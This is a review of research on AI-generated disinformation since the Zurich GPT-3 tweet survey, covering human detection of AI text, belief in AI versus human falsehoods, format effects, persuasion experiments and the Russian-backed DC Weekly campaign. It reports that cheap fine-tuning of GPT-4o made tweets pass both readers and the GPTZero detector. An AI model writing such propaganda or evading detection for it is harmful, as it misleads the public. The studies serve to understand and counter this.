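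The respondents chose to take part. The advertisements for the main survey appeared about 370,000 times and brought in 869 responses. Spitale and colleagues had advertised the pilot as a chance to test whether one could spot AI writing, which would appeal most to people who like such challenges. They acknowledge that they studied only English-speaking Facebook users.

The percentages may not apply to people less interested or less educated than the respondents, who might accept more falsehoods overall. But the makeup of the sample does not explain the gap between GPT-3 and human writers, because the software gave every respondent a random selection of tweets from both sources. A less interested or less educated group might show the same gap, or none.

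## What later studies found

Spitale predicted in 2023 that the gap between AI-written and human-written disinformation would be larger with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. No one appears to have tested this by repeating the Zurich survey with a newer model, or to have shown the original tweets to new readers. Later experiments used different texts, questions and participants. Most found that readers are poor at recognising AI writing, but results differ on whether AI-written falsehoods are more believable than human ones.

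### Telling AI text from human text

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, published in 2025, made the widest comparison of models. It tested 13, released between 2019 and 2024, on 2,340 people in the UK. Each participant judged 60 texts by a single model, mixed with 60 by human writers. The texts were tweets, replies, Twitter profiles and the openings of news articles for an invented campaign. Some accused a member of parliament of misusing campaign funds, and others gave a false date for a local election.

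For nine of the 13 models, participants took the AI texts for human more than half the time. Llama 3 reached 62% and Gemini 1.0 Pro 59%, and participants took two models' texts for human more often than the texts people had written. Eleven of the models did best on tweets or replies, the texts most like those in the Zurich survey. The models did less well when the text had to sound local. On average, participants took 44% of their texts about the London election date for human, compared with about 50% of those about the politician. The human texts came from another group of researchers, so the experiment compares AI with people imitating a campaign rather than with real propagandists.

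Newer models do not always write more human-sounding tweets. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko asked 250 people to sort tweets on 11 controversial topics into human and AI. Participants were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from unmodified GPT-4o, compared with 50% for respondents in the Zurich survey, which used the older GPT-3. GPT-4o used far more emojis than people do, wrote longer tweets, and rarely mentioned other users or added links.

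Dawkins and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 2,000 ordinary tweets. None of the models they fine-tuned cost more than $26 to train. Accuracy fell to 53.9%. GPTZero, a commercial detection program, classified 94.5% of tweets correctly when the AI ones came from the original model, but only 49.4% when they came from the fine-tuned one.

A little preparation therefore mattered more than the age of the model. The Zurich group had tuned GPT-3, which may be one reason its tweets were harder to recognise than those of the unmodified GPT-4o.

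Two 2026 papers by Loth, Kappes and Pahl extend the question to news. *Can Humans Tell?* concludes that readers cannot distinguish AI-written news from human news, whichever of six models wrote it. *Interrupting the Chain* reports similar results, but the two papers are not independent evidence because both use the same archived dataset. One statistical test in *Can Humans Tell?* implies 2,355 judgments of AI texts, the same number that *Interrupting the Chain* lists.

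That dataset is of little use for comparing AI and human writing, since AI wrote about 98% of the texts. In *Interrupting the Chain*, at most 83 of the 2,438 judgments concern human-written texts, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Some of the reported numbers also conflict. *Can Humans Tell?* reports 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people who each judged at least five texts, which would require at least 5,270 judgments.

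The data are more useful for comparing true and false AI texts. According to *Interrupting the Chain*, participants judged 55.4% of the true AI texts to be human-written, but 41.4% of the false ones. Respondents in the Zurich survey also judged true tweets to be human-written more often than false ones, whoever had written them. People may simply associate accurate text with human authors. However, the two papers by Loth and colleagues describe the rating scale in opposite directions. If *Can Humans Tell?* describes it correctly, participants judged the false texts to be human-written more often.

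### Judging whether a text is true

Participants in *Interrupting the Chain* judged whether each text was real or fake news. They correctly identified 75.1% of the AI-written false texts and 65.8% of the true ones. Respondents in the Zurich survey also did better on GPT-3's false tweets (89%) than on its true ones (84%). The lower scores in the newer study could come from the longer texts, the news topics or the models. Loth and colleagues do not give figures for human-written texts, so their study cannot show whether AI made falsehoods more believable.

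The order probably has more to do with readers than with AI. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants that found people reject true information more often than they accept false information.

Two experiments did compare AI and human falsehoods directly, using newer models than GPT-3. Their results point in opposite directions.

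In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, 988 Americans rated 20 false claims about COVID-19, ten by GPT-4 and ten by people. They rated 49.6% of the human claims as accurate, compared with 36.3% of GPT-4's. This is the reverse of what Spitale predicted, and the 13-percentage-point gap is more than four times as large as the one in the Zurich survey.

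The researchers suggest that false tweets by people may contain grammatical mistakes that give them away, while news is usually free of such mistakes whoever writes it. This could explain why GPT-4 had no advantage, but not why it did so much worse. The choice of claims is a more likely cause. The human claims came from fact-checking websites and an earlier study. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are already spreading, so these had probably already attracted readers. The researchers only told GPT-4 to write "an incorrect statement about COVID-19" and didn't ask it to be convincing. One result was the claim that the coronavirus spreads only in cold weather or dry places.

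The Americans accepted far more of the human falsehoods than the Zurich respondents did, perhaps because they had no quiz to put them on guard and did not know that every claim was false. They also judged GPT-4's claims faster than human ones, as the Zurich respondents had done with GPT-3's tweets, but the Americans' faster judgments went with less belief.

Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, ran a much larger experiment in May and June 2025, showing about 27,000 people in 27 European countries short news items about Russia's war in Ukraine. For the AI versions, they gave GPT-4o a headline from a human item and asked for a similar title, some more text and a picture. The human and AI versions therefore made much the same claim, which avoids the main problem with the COVID-19 comparison.

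Participants rated each item from 1 (does not seem real at all) to 4 (seems completely real). The AI versions of the fake items scored very slightly higher than the human versions. The gap was about the same for true items. In countries that do not border Russia or Ukraine, the AI versions of these scored 2.64 and the human versions 2.57. The AI versions had extra detail and new pictures, so the writing may not have caused even this small difference.

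| Study | AI texts | Rating of false AI texts | Rating of false human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues | GPT-3 tweets, mostly on health | 11% judged accurate | 8% judged accurate |
| *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* | GPT-4 claims about COVID-19 | 36.3% judged accurate | 49.6% judged accurate |
| Stefkovics and Gere | GPT-4o news items with pictures | 2.19 out of 4 | 2.14 out of 4 |

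The table's figures for Stefkovics and Gere come from the countries that do not border Russia or Ukraine. The gap was the same size in the countries that do.

The first and last rows are easier to compare in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By a rough conversion, the gap was about 0.07 for false news items and about 0.10 for false tweets in the Zurich survey. GPT-4o's advantage was therefore no larger than GPT-3's, and GPT-4 had none. Neither result supports Spitale's prediction, although the texts differ too much for a fair test. Both experiments also used few texts, so, as with the Zurich survey, it is hard to generalise from those texts to the model that wrote them. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which these results do not cover.

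### Style and format

The Zurich group attributed GPT-3's advantage to clearer writing. One way to test that idea is to have AI rewrite human posts while keeping most of their content. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, did this with six real posts from before 2020. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Gemma 3, each rewrote every post using four prompts. The researchers asked 214 people to rate some of the originals and rewritten versions without telling them that AI was involved.

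The rewritten posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.093 to 0.125. Joos and colleagues had expected a gain, and their pilot with 20 people had suggested one. The result suggests that polishing posts with AI does little to increase trust on average. This evidence is weaker for tweets, because LinkedIn users tend to write carefully already and because trusting an author differs from judging a claim accurate.

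Posts scored 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness when the researchers asked the models to add an idea that was not in the original than when they asked only for the post to be refined. The models had made up the extra content, and nobody had verified it. The difference raises the possibility that AI text gains credibility more from added substance than from smoother sentences, which the Zurich survey could not examine.

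Participants in the LinkedIn experiment identified the source correctly in 49.1% of judgments and answered "don't know" in 13.2%. Excluding the "don't know" answers, they were right 56.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When in doubt, they tended to assume that a person had written the post.

How a text is presented can matter more than who wrote it. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero showed 405 people in Poland four health texts, two true and two false. Each participant saw all four as online articles, as ChatGPT conversations or as forum posts, with the content kept as similar as possible. They rated credibility from 1 to 5:

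| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

Format did not significantly affect how credible the true texts seemed, but participants found false claims more credible in a chatbot's answer than in an article, and most credible in a forum. The forum version included a username suggesting medical expertise, which may have contributed. The experiment used only two false texts, so another study could easily get different numbers. Still, it shows that a survey may miss a lot by presenting everything as anonymous tweets. People now often ask chatbots about their health and may get false answers with no propagandist involved. The experiment is also relevant to this danger, which the Zurich group did not study.

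### Changing minds and behaviour

Judging a tweet accurate is different from being persuaded by it. Someone who already believes that vaccines are safe can rate a tweet saying so as accurate without changing their mind. To measure persuasion, researchers have to compare the beliefs of people who read a message with those of similar people who did not. Sharing a tweet is different from both, because people pass on posts that amuse or anger them, sometimes without considering whether they are true.

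In the COVID-19 experiment, participants found GPT-4's claims much less believable than human ones, but they were willing to share 11.94% of them, compared with 11.59% of the human claims. The difference was not statistically significant. *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* also reports a correlation of only 0.16 between judging a claim accurate and being willing to share it, where 1 would be a perfect match. Stefkovics and Gere likewise found almost no difference in sharing, with participants willing to share 31% of AI items and 29% of human ones, counting true and false items together. Both experiments asked people what they would share and did not observe what they actually shared.

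The best evidence on how persuasive GPT-3 itself is comes from an experiment from December 2021, reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns probably linked to Russia or Iran and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall with Mexico.

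| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Articles by GPT-3 | 43.5% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |

A later study compared GPT-3 with people who write propaganda for a living, which the Zurich survey did not do. Participants rated GPT-3's articles at least as trustworthy and well written as the original propaganda articles, but GPT-3's articles had about five-sixths of the persuasive effect.

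With a little human help, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of the 18 articles did not make the intended claim, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, no longer significantly below the figure for the original propaganda. When the researchers improved the prompts and kept only the most persuasive article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That figure is probably too favourable to GPT-3, because the researchers used the same survey answers to choose the articles, and some will have come first partly by luck.

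Michael Tomz, one of the researchers, expected newer models to do better. According to Stanford HAI's *The Disinformation Machine*, a model like GPT-4 would probably persuade more people and need less human help. Other evidence suggests that the gains may be modest. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites an earlier test of 24 language models, which found that larger models were only marginally more persuasive and that their advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic. If so, a model that already does both would gain less from being larger, at least for single written messages.

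All these experiments showed people texts that researchers had chosen. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, instead studied a real campaign by DC Weekly, the Russian-backed site mentioned earlier, which posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other websites word for word. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a political slant. The date is unusually clear because the operators accidentally left notes from the model in some articles, and one note named GPT-3.

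After it began using AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period. It also covered a wider range of subjects, since the operators could take mainstream or Russian-language reports and add the slant they wanted. In a survey experiment, Wack and colleagues found that the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. The researchers cannot rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, such as hiring more people.

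Most of the AI-written articles seem to have served to make the site look genuine. The operators used that appearance to spread more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one story, that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. GPT-3 mainly helped this campaign by producing plenty of material cheaply, and the operators did not need it to write more believably than people. Soon after the BBC exposed the site in December 2023, several near-copies appeared, posing as news outlets in other American cities.
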